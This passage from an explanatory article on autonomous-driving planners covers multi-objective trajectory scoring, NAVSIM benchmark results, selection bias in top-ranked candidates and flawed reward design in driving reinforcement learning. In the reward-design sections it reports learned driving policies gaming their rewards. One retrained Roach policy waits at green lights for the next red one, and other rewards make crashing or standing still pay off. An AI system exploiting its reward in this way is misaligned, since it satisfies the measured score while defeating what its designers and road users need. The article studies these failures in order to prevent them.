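The penalty for predicting 0.9 is 0.11 if the trajectory passes and 2.30 if it fails. If the network receives many scenes that it can't distinguish, and a trajectory passes in nine out of ten of them, predicting 0.9 for all of them gives the lowest average penalty. Such outputs can therefore be read roughly as probabilities of passing.

### Hydra-MDP, step by step

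Hydra-MDP, with which Li and colleagues won the 2024 NAVSIM challenge, is an early planner of this kind, and later ones build on it. Its designers proceeded as follows:

1. They drew 700,000 trajectories at random from a large collection of recorded drives, sorted them into clusters and kept the centre of each cluster. This gave a fixed list of 4,096 or 8,192 candidates, which is the same for every scene. Each candidate covers four seconds, with a position and heading every tenth of a second.
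2. They simulated every candidate in every training scene and stored its score on each metric.
3. They trained a network that takes camera images and laser scans of the surroundings. It has a separate output for each metric, and one more that predicts how close each candidate is to what the human driver did.
4. They combined the outputs in a weighted sum of logarithms, and the planner takes the candidate with the highest total.
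5. They found the weights by grid search, which means trying many combinations and keeping the one that works best.

The sum in the fourth step is

*w*₁ log(imitation) + *w*₂ log(no collision) + *w*₃ log(drivable area) + *w*₄ log(5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress)

The best weights were typically between 0.01 and 0.1 for *w*₁, between 0.1 and 1 for *w*₂ and *w*₃, and between 1 and 10 for *w*₄. The imitation score can still affect the ranking despite its small weight. Its training targets fall off exponentially with the squared distance from the human's path, so two candidates' scores can differ by many orders of magnitude, and even a small multiple of the logarithm can separate them.

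Li and colleagues compared several versions with 8,192 candidates:

| Version | No collision | Drivable area | Progress | PDM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 97.2 | 89.1 | 76.0 | 80.9 |
| Trained on the overall score | 97.5 | 88.9 | 74.8 | 80.2 |
| Trained on separate scores | 97.9 | 91.7 | 77.6 | 83.0 |
| Separate scores, tuned weights | 98.1 | 96.1 | 77.8 | 85.7 |
| The same, with progress added | 98.3 | 96.0 | 78.7 | 86.5 |

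Training on the overall score did slightly worse than pure imitation, even though the benchmark measures that score. Li and colleagues attribute this to the score's irregular distribution. A trajectory that just clips the edge of the road scores zero, while one a few centimetres to the side may score 0.9. A single output has to learn all such jumps, whatever their cause, while separate outputs each have only one kind to learn.

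*Driving on Registers* repeated the comparison in 2026 with a different design, so the evidence no longer comes from a single network. Its planner reached 90.0 when it predicted six separate scores and 88.2 when it predicted one overall score. The paper gives much the same explanation, that the parts of the formula are probably easier to learn than its result.

Tuning the weights helped almost as much as separating the scores had. Most of the gain from tuning was in staying on the road, where the score rose from 91.7 to 96.1.

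### What the tuned weights do to a predicted risk

Taken literally, those weights are alarming. A weighted sum of logarithms ranks candidates like a product of powers, so the relevant quantity is the ratio of *w*₄, the weight on the averaged part, to *w*₂, the weight on avoiding collisions. This ratio is 1 in the benchmark's own formula, but it can be anything from 1 to 100 within the ranges that Li and colleagues give.

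Take a candidate with no predicted collision risk, and a second one whose averaged part (time to collision, comfort and progress) is 5% higher. If nothing else differs, the planner prefers the second candidate as long as its predicted collision risk is below the following limit:

| Ratio of *w*₄ to *w*₂ | Highest collision risk accepted for a 5% gain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 39% |
| 100 | 99% |

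At the far end of the range, the collision output has almost no influence. Yet the planner's no-collision score rose slightly in the tests with tuned weights, from 97.9 to 98.1.

There are probably several reasons. The time-to-collision score, which is usually poor when a collision is likely, is in the part with the large weight. The imitation term also favours what human drivers did, and they rarely hit anything. The weights also partly compensate for the network's errors in predicting each score, so they are specific to that trained network. If somebody improved the collision output, the planner would miss much of the benefit until a new search replaced the old weights.

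### DrivoR separates proposing from scoring

DrivoR, the planner that *Driving on Registers* introduced in January 2026, generates 64 new candidate paths for each scene, rather than choosing from a fixed list that is the same for an empty motorway and a crowded junction. Training corrects only the candidate closest to the path the human drove, which leaves the others free to differ. Correcting all of them would pull them towards the same path.

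A second network scores the proposals. It receives only the finished trajectory and the scene, with none of the proposing network's internal information, and its training corrections do not flow back into the proposing network. Separating the two jobs improved the planner's score on validation scenes from 84.7 with one shared network to 86.8 with two networks that still exchanged information and corrections, and to 90.0 with full separation.

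Proposing trajectories and scoring them seem to require different information. The proposing network relied on the front camera, even for left turns, while the scoring network used the left or rear camera when a trajectory turned sharply or risked a collision.

DrivoR also scored higher with more candidates, up to 64. Its score was 80.1 with one candidate, 87.6 with eight and 90.0 with 64, and doubling the number to 128 did not raise it further.

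An engineer can change the weights at run time without retraining, because the six predicted scores stay separate until the last step. The paper tests this on the second version of NAVSIM with the strengthened veto described earlier, raising the power on collisions from 1 to 10. The planner then did better on the safety and comfort measures but made less progress.

The result is in the expected direction, but two things weaken the evidence. The researchers tuned the weights on a set of seven scenes that overlaps with the test scenes, though the benchmark's organisers approved its use. They also compared the cautious planner with their model for the first version of NAVSIM. That model's final training took 25 passes through the data, against 10 for the second version, so the weights may not account for the whole difference.

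Changing the weights also can't make a planner cautious if all its proposed trajectories are fast, because it can only choose among those trajectories. In another experiment, the proposing network was also trained on a sped-up copy of each human drive. This raised the score on the first version of the benchmark from 90.0 to 90.6, but lowered it on the seven scenes of the second version from 39.4 to 37.8.

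### CLOVER learns from undominated candidates

CLOVER (Ang et al., May 2026) keeps DrivoR's two networks but changes how they learn. It tackles the proposing network's reliance on a single human trajectory per scene, when keeping the same speed, braking or moving over might all have been fine.

In the first stage of training, Ang and colleagues use a program to generate 261 alternative trajectories for each scene by varying speed and sideways position. Some of these stop and go, brake late or leave the road. The benchmark's evaluator scores up to 180 of them. From those that score above 0.8, the program picks up to eight that are far apart, and the proposing network learns to have at least one proposal close to each.

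The second stage alternates between training the scorer and training the proposing network for 30 cycles. In each cycle, the scorer first learns the true labels of the current proposals. Then a frozen copy of the proposing network generates candidates, the scorer predicts their score vectors, and the proposing network learns to cover the good ones, including those that no other candidate dominates on the predicted scores. Behind the van, the network would learn to propose Wait, Edge out and Overtake, even if the benchmark's formula ranked one of them far above the others. A further penalty discourages the network from drifting too far from its frozen copy.

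The complete method scored 94.5 on the first version of NAVSIM. The planner scored 93.7 with neither stage, 94.1 with only the first and 93.8 with only the second, the refinement stage. Refinement therefore adds little to the score unless the network already proposes varied trajectories.

Ang and colleagues also tested whether undominated candidates make better targets than those with the highest overall scores. Learning from the top overall scorers gave 93.9, requiring those scorers to be some distance apart gave 94.3, and learning from undominated candidates gave 94.5. The differences are small, but three training runs of the main method varied by less than 0.02 points. Most of the benefit seems to come from variety, since the distance requirement alone produced two-thirds of the gain. Undominated candidates provide variety without anyone having to choose how far apart two trajectories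 should be.

It only affects which candidates the planner proposes. When CLOVER drives, it still ranks those candidates with the benchmark's formula, so it doesn't use an undominated compromise that the formula rates poorly.

### Where NAVSIM results stand

CLOVER leads the first version of the benchmark in the comparison that Ang and colleagues published in May 2026. DrivoR scores slightly higher than CLOVER when it trains on 134,000 additional simulated examples.

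| | No collision | Drivable area | Progress | PDM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 99.0 | 98.9 | 90.0 | 93.7 |
| CLOVER | 99.1 | 99.0 | 91.7 | 94.5 |
| DrivoR with simulated data | 99.1 | 99.2 | 91.6 | 94.6 |
| Human driver | 100 | 100 | 87.5 | 94.8 |

Some papers report figures as high as 94.9 by using the benchmark's true labels to pick the best of several proposals. A car couldn't do this because it doesn't have those labels while driving.

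The planners' overall scores are now nearly as high as the human drivers'. The humans lose almost nothing except on progress, while the planners make more progress but lose about a point on collisions and another on leaving the road. A passenger would hardly consider these records equivalent, even though the overall scores are close.

The second version of the benchmark leaves more room for improvement. On its hard two-stage test, DrivoR and CLOVER both score 48.3, and DrivoR reaches 54.6 with the extra simulated data. RiSE-Drive, which accounts for each candidate's possible bad outcomes, scores 51.3. These totals are not comparable with the scores above, and the scores for separate objectives are more informative. CLOVER's no-collision score drops from 99.4 in the first stage to 89.8 in the second, which starts the car away from its recorded position. Its drivable-area score drops from 98.0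 to 88.2.

The way these planners learn may explain part of that drop. Hydra-MDP, DrivoR and CLOVER all learn by supervision on logged scenes. Training compares the network's predictions with labels, but the car never drives the trajectory the planner chooses, so the planner gets no practice at recovering from its own choices. It would get that practice from trial and error in a simulator, which is how the planner CaRL learns. *Driving on Registers* calls its scorer a reward function and the whole planner a policy, but those terms describe how the planner chooses, and its learning is still supervised.

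### Why the winner's score tends to be too high

Picking the candidate with the highest score favours both good candidates and those the scorer overrates.

If 64 candidates are equally good and the scorer's errors are independent and normally distributed, the candidate with the largest positive error wins, and its score is too high by about 2.3 standard deviations on average. For example, if every candidate's true score is 0.8 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, the winner's predicted score will average about 0.92. With 8,192 candidates, the average excess is about 3.8 standard deviations.

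When all the candidates are equally good, this only makes the planner too optimistic. But it can make the planner choose a worse trajectory when the scorer is less accurate about some kinds of trajectory than others. Suppose 32 ordinary candidates have a true score of 0.8 and errors with a standard deviation of 0.02, while 32 unusual ones have a true score of 0.7 and errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest-scoring ordinary candidate will score about 0.84 and the highest-scoring unusual one about 0.91. The planner will pick an unusual candidate, which is worse, more than nine times out of ten.

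Real scorers aren't necessarily this bad. Trajectories a few centimetres apart give the network similar inputs, so their scores tend to have similar errors, and an error that raises all the scores equally doesn't affect the ranking. More importantly, a well-trained scorer does not output the true score plus random noise. If its predictions were as accurate as its inputs allow, it would give moderate scores to trajectories its inputs contained little information about, and the top-ranked trajectory's score would be right on average.

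Some of CLOVER's results suggest this. Proposals with a predicted score of at least 0.95 had a true average of 0.975, which shows no sign of general overestimation in that range. However, about 3% of them had a true score below 0.9, and a planner needs to avoid those.

The clearest measurement of what selection loses comes from Yao, Li and colleagues, in *DriveSuprim*, a paper from the AAAI 2026 conference. They ranked each scene's candidates by predicted score and then looked up the true scores near the top of the ranking:

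| Candidates considered | True score of the best one |
|---|---|
| Top choice only | 91.9 |
| Top 4 | 94.5 |
| Top 16 | 96.1 |
| Top 256 | 98.7 |

On average, the best of the scorer's first 16 candidates scored 4.2 points higher than its top choice. The gap is similar for CLOVER, whose choice scores 94.5 while the best of its 64 candidates scores 99.4.

The gap is an upper limit on what better scoring could recover, because part of it comes from information that no scorer has. Identifying the best of 16 requires knowing what the other road users went on to do, and a scorer can't know that when the car has to choose. If two trajectories each have a 95% chance of passing, depending on what a cyclist does next, even a perfect scorer will sometimes pick the one that fails.

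Near-ties at the top can also make successive plans inconsistent. The planner chooses repeatedly as it drives, so when several candidates have almost the same score, small changes in the predictions can make it switch between them. On the single-stage scenes of NAVSIM v2, CLOVER scored only 35.0 for consistency between successive plans. Ang and colleagues then subtracted a penalty for straying from the trajectory of a steadier planner trained only to imitate. Consistency rose to 75.5 and the overall score rose from 89.3 to 90.4, though progress fell somewhat.

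### Scoring the shortlist again

Yao and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the candidates scorers are trained on. Most of the thousands of candidates are obviously bad, such as a sharp left turn on a straight road, so the network mostly learns to reject those and gets little training in telling apart the few that look reasonable.

Their planner therefore scores in two rounds. It first rates all 8,192 candidates and keeps the best 256. A second set of layers, trained only on such shortlists, then rates those again. On NAVSIM v2 this raised the score from 81.4 to 82.4. Adding the same number of layers without the shortlist raised it only to 81.7, so most of the gain doesn't come from the model's larger size.

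Yao and colleagues also soften the pass/fail labels, which can be more clear-cut than the network's sensor data justifies. They keep a second copy of the network, whose parameters are a running average of the first copy's, and move each label by up to 0.15 towards the second copy's prediction. Together with rotated camera images, which give the network more practice at turns, this brought the score to 83.1.

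### Training samples from the edge of failure

*Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* is by Li and colleagues, a different group from the one behind Hydra-MDP. It starts from the observation that a competent planner's proposals are mostly safe and similar to one another, so a scorer trained on them gets few examples near the boundary between passing and failing.

They therefore create such examples, either by bending the human's recorded path sideways towards the edge of the road or by pushing the car forwards along it towards the vehicle in front. Each method gives up to four samples per scene, one near miss and three violations of increasing size. For the vehicle in front, these are a gap of half a metre and overlaps of 0.2, 0.6 and 1 metre. A program searches for the smallest shift that produces each result in the simulator, because the simulated car doesn't follow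 a path exactly and can smooth away a shift of a few centimetres.

Li and colleagues tested the samples on two existing planners that they left unchanged, training only a new scorer, which took about 50 minutes on one graphics card. The table gives extended scores on NAVSIM v2, with the new scorers' results averaged over three training runs:

| Scorer's training data | DiffusionDrive | MeanFuser |
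|---|---|---|
| No new scorer | 88.3 | 89.5 |
| The planner's own proposals | 89.7 | 90.1 |
| The same, plus random samples | 89.7 | 90.2 |
| The same, plus designed samples | 90.1 | 90.4 |

The comparison with random samples shows that most of the gain comes from where the samples lie rather than from having more of them. The gain is small, though. The designed samples closed 5.5% of the gap to the best available candidates on DiffusionDrive and 6.9% on MeanFuser. With MeanFuser, the share of scenes in which the planner chose a trajectory that collided or left the road fell from 3.70% to 3.35%. Progress and lane keeping got slightly worse on both planners.

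This scorer's outputs also differ in meaning from those of the earlier scorers. It is trained with *focal loss*, a penalty that gives extra weight to labels the network predicts badly. This helps with rare failures but pulls the predictions towards 0.5. For a trajectory with a 90% chance of passing, the penalty is lowest at a prediction of about 0.7, not 0.9, so a score of 0.7 doesn't mean a 30% chance of a crash. In a formula that multiplies the scores, these lower predictions make the planner considerably more cautious about small risks.

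### Averaging several scorers

Averaging several scorers also reduces the winner's error. If three scorers make independent errors of the same size, averaging their scores reduces the error by a factor of √3. Among 64 equally good candidates, the winner's error then falls from 2.3 to about 1.35 standard deviations of a single scorer's error.

For the 2024 challenge, Li and colleagues combined the predictions of three versions of Hydra-MDP with different image-processing networks. The combination scored 91.0, while two of the versions scored 89.9 and 90.3 on their own. That is a modest gain for running three networks. All three learned from the same scenes and labels, so they may have made many of the same errors, which averaging can't remove.

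Using a single, much larger network hasn't helped much either. Ang and colleagues gave several scorers the same CLOVER proposals to rank. The proposals chosen by their standard scorer scored 92.4 on test scenes, and those chosen by a scorer built on a five-billion-parameter video generator scored 92.8. The large scorer reached 97.7 on the training scenes, so much of what it had learned did not carry over to new ones.

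### World models with too few crashes

A video generator can also produce the scores more directly. A driving world model uses the current camera image and a candidate trajectory to generate a video of what the camera would show if the car followed that trajectory. A reward function then checks the video for collisions and close approaches. But driving world models learn from ordinary driving records, in which even dangerous moments almost always end safely. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (November 2026) measures the effect of training on such records.

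The researchers took 100 dashcam recordings that end in a crash. For each one, they gave two existing models, Vista and GEM, the image from half a second before impact and the path the car actually took. Vista generated a crash in 9% of the scenes and GEM in 12%. In many of the other videos, the car slowed down or left the path it had been given, or the gap to the other vehicle stopped closing. Sometimes the other vehicle vanished. A new model, trained on a roughly equal mix of ordinary driving and accident videos, generated a crash in 86% of the scenes.

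The new model's videos also led to better choices than Vista's. In 200 difficult NAVSIM scenes, two planners each proposed a trajectory and only one succeeded. Choosing between the trajectories with Vista's videos gave an average score of 0.637, and using the new model's videos raised it to 0.783. Perfect choices would have given 0.959. In a test with a real van and a pedestrian dummy, the choice was between driving on and braking. Once the dummy had started to cross, the new model's videos led to braking every time, compared with 30% of the time for Vista's.

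Scorers that learn from simulator labels have less of this problem, because many of their training trajectories run into something. But in those crashes only the car does something unusual, while the other road users replay a recorded drive that ended safely. Another driver suddenly swerving into the car's path is probably about as rare in a scorer's training data as in Vista's.

The fix also causes more false alarms. On uneventful clips from the accident collection, the new model generated a crash 8% of the time, compared with 2% for Vista and GEM, though on a standard set of ordinary driving no model exceeded 1%. If one situation in a thousand were about to end in a crash, a false-alarm rate of 1% would mean about 12 false alarms for every real crash the model predicted, and a rate of 8% would mean about 93. In the van test, the new model made three mistakes, each time braking just before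 the dummy began to cross. That does little harm at low speed on a closed route, but unnecessary braking in traffic is itself a risk.

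## What goes wrong when objectives or weights are poorly chosen

A planner with perfect predictions can still choose badly if its designer picked the wrong objectives or weights. The weights may give one objective too much influence relative to another, or an important objective may be missing. Two scores may count the same outcome, or a score may measure a proxy for the outcome that matters. Some scores also trap a learning system in a poor solution, because every small change from there lowers the total score.

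Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning for driving, where the reward is usually a sum of several terms. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) examined the rewards in 19 papers, most of them from leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and studied ten closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward and training setup, so Knox and colleagues had to write to the researchers behind the other nine.

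### A wrong exchange rate

The driving simulator CARLA came out in 2017 with this reward, as Knox and colleagues report it:

reward = progress + 0.05 × speed − 0.00002 × damage − 2 × pavement − 2 × other lane

Each term is the change since the last step. Progress is in metres, speed is in km/h, damage runs from 0 to 1, and the last two terms are the shares of the car that overlap the pavement and the other lane. Wrecking the car lowers the reward by as much as losing a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress, while moving entirely onto the pavement lowers it by as much as losing two metres. The damage weight would make sense only if damage were measured in very large numbers, so this may partly be a mistake of scale. A crash also ends the episode, so the car loses the reward for all the progress it would have made afterwards.

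A penalty for delay can go wrong in the same way. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that if each step of waiting carries a small penalty, a car stuck behind a stationary obstacle may score higher by hitting it than by waiting. In one of the ten papers, the reward function subtracted 0.01 every fifth of a second and 10 for a collision, so waiting for 200 seconds would lose as much reward as hitting the obstacle. Episodes in that paper lasted a minute at most, so the problem couldn't show up there.

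### Missing and duplicate objectives

*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward from 2023 that penalised only collisions and leaving the road. It had no term for progress, so a car could get the best possible score by standing still, provided the surrounding traffic reacted to it. The car still learned to drive, partly because it was also trained to imitate human drivers.

No choice of weights can make up for a missing objective. Knox and colleagues list eight things that a driving reward should cover: progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the car, the passengers' experience and effects on everyone outside the car. They judged that all ten rewards they examined left out at least one, though they call this judgment highly subjective. Abouelazm and colleagues found nine papers that left out comfort. They also criticise the common practice of giving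 every collision the same penalty, which penalises a slow bump as heavily as hitting a pedestrian at speed.

Counting an outcome twice is harder to notice. Knox and colleagues give the example of a reward with one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs. Both include damage to the car, but removing either would leave something out, because only the collision penalty covers injuries and only the repair penalty covers ordinary wear. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, harm to other objects, and repairs, then dropping the repair part.

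In the van example, a duplicate objective can change the decision. With equal weights on progress and safety, Overtake scores 0.55 and Wait 0.5, so the car overtakes. Suppose the designer adds a clearance score that turns out to be a copy of the safety score, and gives all three a weight of one third. Wait now scores 0.67 and Overtake 0.4, so the car waits. Safety has twice the influence of progress, even though the three weights are equal. Some overlap is useful, though. The collision and time-to-collision terms of the PDM score overlap, and this makes a planner more careful when its predictions are uncertain.

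### Rewarding a stand-in for the outcome

A driving reward often includes terms for things that good drivers tend to do, such as keeping to the middle of the lane. Designers add these terms because the outcomes they care about, such as arriving safely, may come minutes after the decisions that caused them, which makes learning slow. This is called *reward shaping*. Knox and colleagues found it in at least 13 of the 19 papers they reviewed. The shaping terms included rewards for overtaking and penalties for changing lanes, turning the wheel or using the turn signal.

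Objectives sometimes reward driving habits in situations where those habits are wrong. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. In one study, cars in a racing game were rewarded during training for staying near the centre of the track. According to the paper, this is partly why they failed to find the best racing line.

Time spent in the middle of the lane has no value of its own, so a car that gives up something of real value to get more of it makes the trip worse. Knox and colleagues argue that fuel use is different because it is a real cost, so giving up a little of something else to save fuel can make the whole trip better. A penalty for fuel use could discourage a car from accelerating out of danger, but if the weights are right, avoiding the crash will far outweigh the fuel.

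Even progress can be a stand-in for the real objective. If progress is measured in the natural way, as the share of the route covered, a taxi that always stops halfway scores the same on average as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the taxi that cancels, since a passenger left halfway may be worse off than one who never set out.

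Shaping can be safe if it leaves the best policies unchanged. One standard method rewards the agent for reaching a more promising state and subtracts the same amount for going back, so driving in circles yields no net reward. Knox and colleagues studied ten papers closely. Eight used shaping, but none of the eight separated it from the true reward or discussed whether it was safe.

### Eight checks and a parked car

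Knox and colleagues turned these problems into eight checks. Failing any of the first five means the reward has a fault, while failing any of the last three is only a warning.

| Check | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for how to drive instead of for the outcome |
| Preference order | A trip that people think is worse gets a higher return |
| Indifference point | The reward accepts more risk than people would |
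| Loopholes | The policy earns reward through behaviour nobody wanted |
| Missing objectives | An outcome that matters has no term |
| Redundant objectives | Two terms measure the same outcome |
| Trial and error | Designers adjusted the reward until the policy looked good |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the reward or task |

To check the preference order, they compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car. The comparison was possible for nine of the ten rewards, since the tenth came from a simulation in which collisions couldn't happen. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher return. Here are their estimates for four of the nine:

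| Reward | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA's original reward (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Crossing an intersection (2018) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a roundabout (2019) | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| City driving (2020) | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |

Only the intersection reward ranks the three trips correctly. The roundabout reward has the usual problem, which is that its collision penalty is too small. A car driving at 5 m/s earns 5 points every tenth of a second and loses 10 points for a collision, so the penalty cancels only the points from a fifth of a second of driving.

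The estimates assume particular speeds and route lengths, and they ignore discounting, which most of the papers used in training. One of the seven failures was the racing game, which shouldn't be judged by road standards. But most of the gaps are so large that different assumptions would hardly change the result.

### The indifference point

A reward can rank the three trips correctly and still accept far too much risk. To measure this, Knox and colleagues asked how often a car would have to arrive safely for driving to be exactly as good as staying parked. Let *p* be the chance of arriving safely and 1 − *p* the chance of crashing halfway. If G is the return for each trip, the two choices are equal when

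G(parked) = *p* × G(safe) + (1 − *p*) × G(crash)

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = [G(parked) − G(crash)] / [G(safe) − G(crash)]

For the intersection, the reward is −0.01 for every fifth of a second, −10 for a collision and +1 for getting across. A safe crossing takes about four seconds, or 20 steps, and returns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A crash halfway comes after ten steps and returns −10.1. Staying put for the full 20 seconds costs 100 steps and returns −1. Therefore

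*p* = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835

Under this reward, driving is worthwhile as long as the car crashes on fewer than about one crossing in six.

For every crash, the car makes *p*/(1 − *p*), or about 5.06, safe crossings, plus half a crossing before the crash. A crossing is about 20 metres long, so the car travels 5.56 × 20, or about 110 metres, per collision.

The strictest of the nine rewards required about one kilometre per collision, which would allow a car to crash 2,000 times as often as drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the US. Knox and colleagues estimated theVS teenagers' crash rate by taking the rate for all American drivers of that age, who crash more per kilometre than any other age group, and multiplying it by 37 for the extra risk from drinking over the legal limit. The estimate is rough and counts only crashes reported to the police.

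The comparison implies that a drunk teenager drives roughly 2,000 km per collision, or 100,000 crossings of this intersection. At that rate, a designer would need a collision penalty of about 180,000 instead of 10 to make driving and staying put equal in the same equation.

### Whether heavy penalties teach a car not to move

With a penalty that large, a car might never learn to drive. Early in training, a car that crashed on one crossing in ten would average a reward of about −18,000, compared with −1 for staying put. It would correctly learn that it shouldn't drive yet, and if it stopped driving it would never improve. On this view, the collision penalty has to be smaller so that the car can gain experience.

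Knox and colleagues accept that a car can get stuck this way but don't think it justifies a lenient reward. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or using careful shaping. They also point out that no fixed penalty suits the whole of training, because the amount that discourages crashes without stopping the car depends on how well the car drives. They propose fixing the true penalty at a level people would accept on the road, beginning training with a much smaller one, and raising it to the true value as the car improves.

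This separates the definition of good driving from the method of teaching it. A designer who knows the true penalty can at least check the finished policy against it. But Knox and colleagues didn't test the proposal. With a penalty of 180,000, a car that crashed more than once in 100,000 crossings would still score higher by staying parked, so the policy would already need to drive very well before the final stages of training.

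### The car that waited at green lights

Some rewards lead a car to stop driving even without a heavy crash penalty. Roach, a planner from 2021, learned in CARLA from a reward that compares the car with a rule-based planner's idea of the right speed, position and heading. An earlier reward of the same kind, the city-driving reward in the table, scores speed as

speed reward = 1 − |desired speed − actual speed| / 40

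with speeds in km/h. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car gets the full point at every step. When the light turns green the desired speed might be 30 km/h, and a car that stays put still gets 0.25. Suppose the light is red for 30 seconds and green for ten. A car that never moves collects 81% of the available speed reward, with no risk of a collision, as long as nothing ends the episode.

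When Jaeger and colleagues retrained Roach on a newer version of CARLA, it sometimes learned to wait at a green light for the next red one. One car did this after about two million training steps. In many training runs the car eventually stopped doing this, but it still slowed down as it approached green lights, presumably to improve its chances of getting a red light.

The rule-based planner also limited how well Roach could drive. It set in advance where the car should change lanes, and the episode ended if the car strayed more than 3.5 metres from the chosen lane. Roach therefore often changed lanes at the planned place and collided with a car coming up in the new lane.

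### A reward based on route completion

Jaeger and colleagues presented a planner called CaRL, with a different reward, at the Conference on Robot Learning in September 2025. At each step the reward is

reward = route completed × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … − T

The route completed is the percentage of the whole route covered in that step, so a full trip is worth at most 100 points. Each *p* is a penalty factor between 0 and 1:

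| Condition | Factor |
|---|---|
| On the pavement or in an oncoming lane | 0 |
| Away from the lane centre | Falls from 1 at the centre to 0 at the lane marking |
| Over the speed limit | Falls from 1 to 0 over the first 8 km/h |
| Collision predicted within a second | 0.5 |
| Uncomfortable driving | From 1 down to 0.5, depending on how many of six limits the car exceeds |

If the car covers 0.2% of the route in one step while driving 4 km/h over the limit and too close to another car, it earns 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05. Serious failures, such as colliding, running a red light or leaving the road, end the episode, so the car can't earn any more. T is an extra penalty of 1 point for collisions and running red lights, and is zero otherwise.

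Jaeger and colleagues compared this reward with Roach's at two mini-batch sizes. A mini-batch is the set of driving steps used for each update of the network, and larger ones make it practical to train on many machines at once. The table gives the average driving score over five training runs, with the standard deviation between runs. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for every infraction.

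| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

With the larger mini-batch, the car trained with the Roach reward stood still on many routes. A stationary car already has the right position and heading, so it receives those rewards in full and loses reward only for speed. By the end of training, the car had begun to accelerate but had not learned to steer.

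Jaeger and colleagues hypothesize that larger mini-batches reduce the random variation between updates that would otherwise help the policy escape from such a poor solution. Alternatively, the network may have had too few updates. The larger mini-batches came from collecting four times as much driving before each round of updates, so if the total amount of driving stayed the same, the network got only a quarter as many updates. Too few updates can't be the whole explanation, though, because CaRL's reward did better under the same conditions.

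The two rewards' best results, 34 and 38, are close given the variation between runs. The new reward helped mainly by allowing much more training. With 300 million steps and a mini-batch of 16,384, CaRL scored 64, compared with 31 for the same design after ten million steps. In the same test, a planner that learned by imitation scored 62 and a rule-based planner scored 73. The rule-based planner had an unfair advantage because it received information about each test scenario that a real car wouldn't have.

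### What CaRL's results show about combining objectives

Jaeger and colleagues describe their approach as optimising a single reward, but CaRL still has objectives for collisions, lanes, speed, following distance and comfort. It multiplies progress by most of them instead of adding them up, so a car earns nothing unless it moves. In Roach's sum, a stationary car still earns points for position and heading. The same property made the product rule a poor choice for the car behind the van, because Wait could never get the highest score. In training it is useful because it removes the reward for standing still.

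Besides multiplying, the new reward dropped the rule-based planner's targets and limited the total a car could earn. The comparison changed all of these at once, so it doesn't show that multiplying caused the difference in results.

Another experiment suggests that adding scores together can work when a car can't easily get stuck. On the nuPlan benchmark, CaRL scored 91.3 when other road users replayed recorded movements and 90.6 when other vehicles reacted to the car. Jaeger and colleagues then added scores for time to collision, speed and comfort to the progress score, in the same proportions as the benchmark, and doubled the training to a billion steps. CaRL's benchmark results rose to 93.9 and 93.1. In preliminary tests in CARLA, the car drove worse with the added terms. In nuPlan, the car starts at the recorded human driver's speed, so it can't begin by standing still, and if it stops,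 a replayed car may run into it.

CaRL's reward has at least one of the faults Knox and colleagues list, because its penalty for leaving the lane centre is a stand-in of the kind they criticise. Jaeger and colleagues kept the penalty because without it the car drove as if lanes didn't exist.

The CARLA reward also fails the parked-car test. A crash halfway earns at most 50 − 1 = 49 points and staying parked earns 0, so driving is better however likely a crash is. Suppose the van is halfway along a one-kilometre route, and passing it takes 20 metres in the oncoming lane, which earn nothing. The car can still earn 48 points if it passes safely, and it loses 1 if it crashes. An attempt with a 90% chance of crashing is therefore worth 0.1 × 48 − 0.9 × 1 = 3.9 points on average, which is more than the car would get by waiting until the episode ends.

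Despite this weakness, CaRL collided less often than Roach, with a rate of 0.36 compared with 2.42 for vehicles, and 0.01 compared with 0.45 for pedestrians. A car that can usually finish its route loses a lot of reward by crashing. The weakness would matter when no safe way forward exists and the right decision is to give up the trip. Jaeger and colleagues deliberately kept the crash penalty small so that an untrained planner wouldn't be punished for starting to drive. Knox and colleagues would allow this leniency early in training but not in the final reward.

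### Setting weights by asking about trade-offs

Most designers have set weights by trial and error. All eight research teams that described their reward design to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the terms or weights until the policy drove acceptably. A reward tuned this way may suit only the learning algorithm, training length and roads used for tuning. Using it to compare algorithms is also unfair, because the one used for tuning has an advantage. Knox and colleagues see nothing wrong with changing a reward if the designer, after watching the car drive, has a different view of what good driving is. The later review by Abouelazm and colleagues found that most papers simply added their terms together, others tuned the weights by hand, and none adapted the reward to the driving context, such as the weather or the type of road.

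A designer could instead ask people questions whose answers determine the weights. For example, the designer could ask someone how safe an action that gets past the van would have to be for them to like it as much as waiting. If the answer is a safety score of 0.8, one unit of progress is worth 0.2 units of safety, so the weight on progress is 0.2/1.2, or about 0.17. The car would then wait, since Overtake scores higher only when that weight is above 0.474. A second question, perhaps about getting halfway past, would test whether the exchange rate is constant. If the two answers imply different rates, no weighted sum matches the person's preferences.

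Money can serve as a common unit. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, which makes a one-in-a-million reduction in the risk of a death worth $11.60. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every objective as a cost or benefit to everyone affected, so that the terms can be added without further weights. They found prices for more outcomes than they had expected, but some outcomes remain difficult to price. Breaking the law, for example, can lead to a fine, hours in court or time in prison, and it imposes costs on the police and courts.

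### Learning from comparisons

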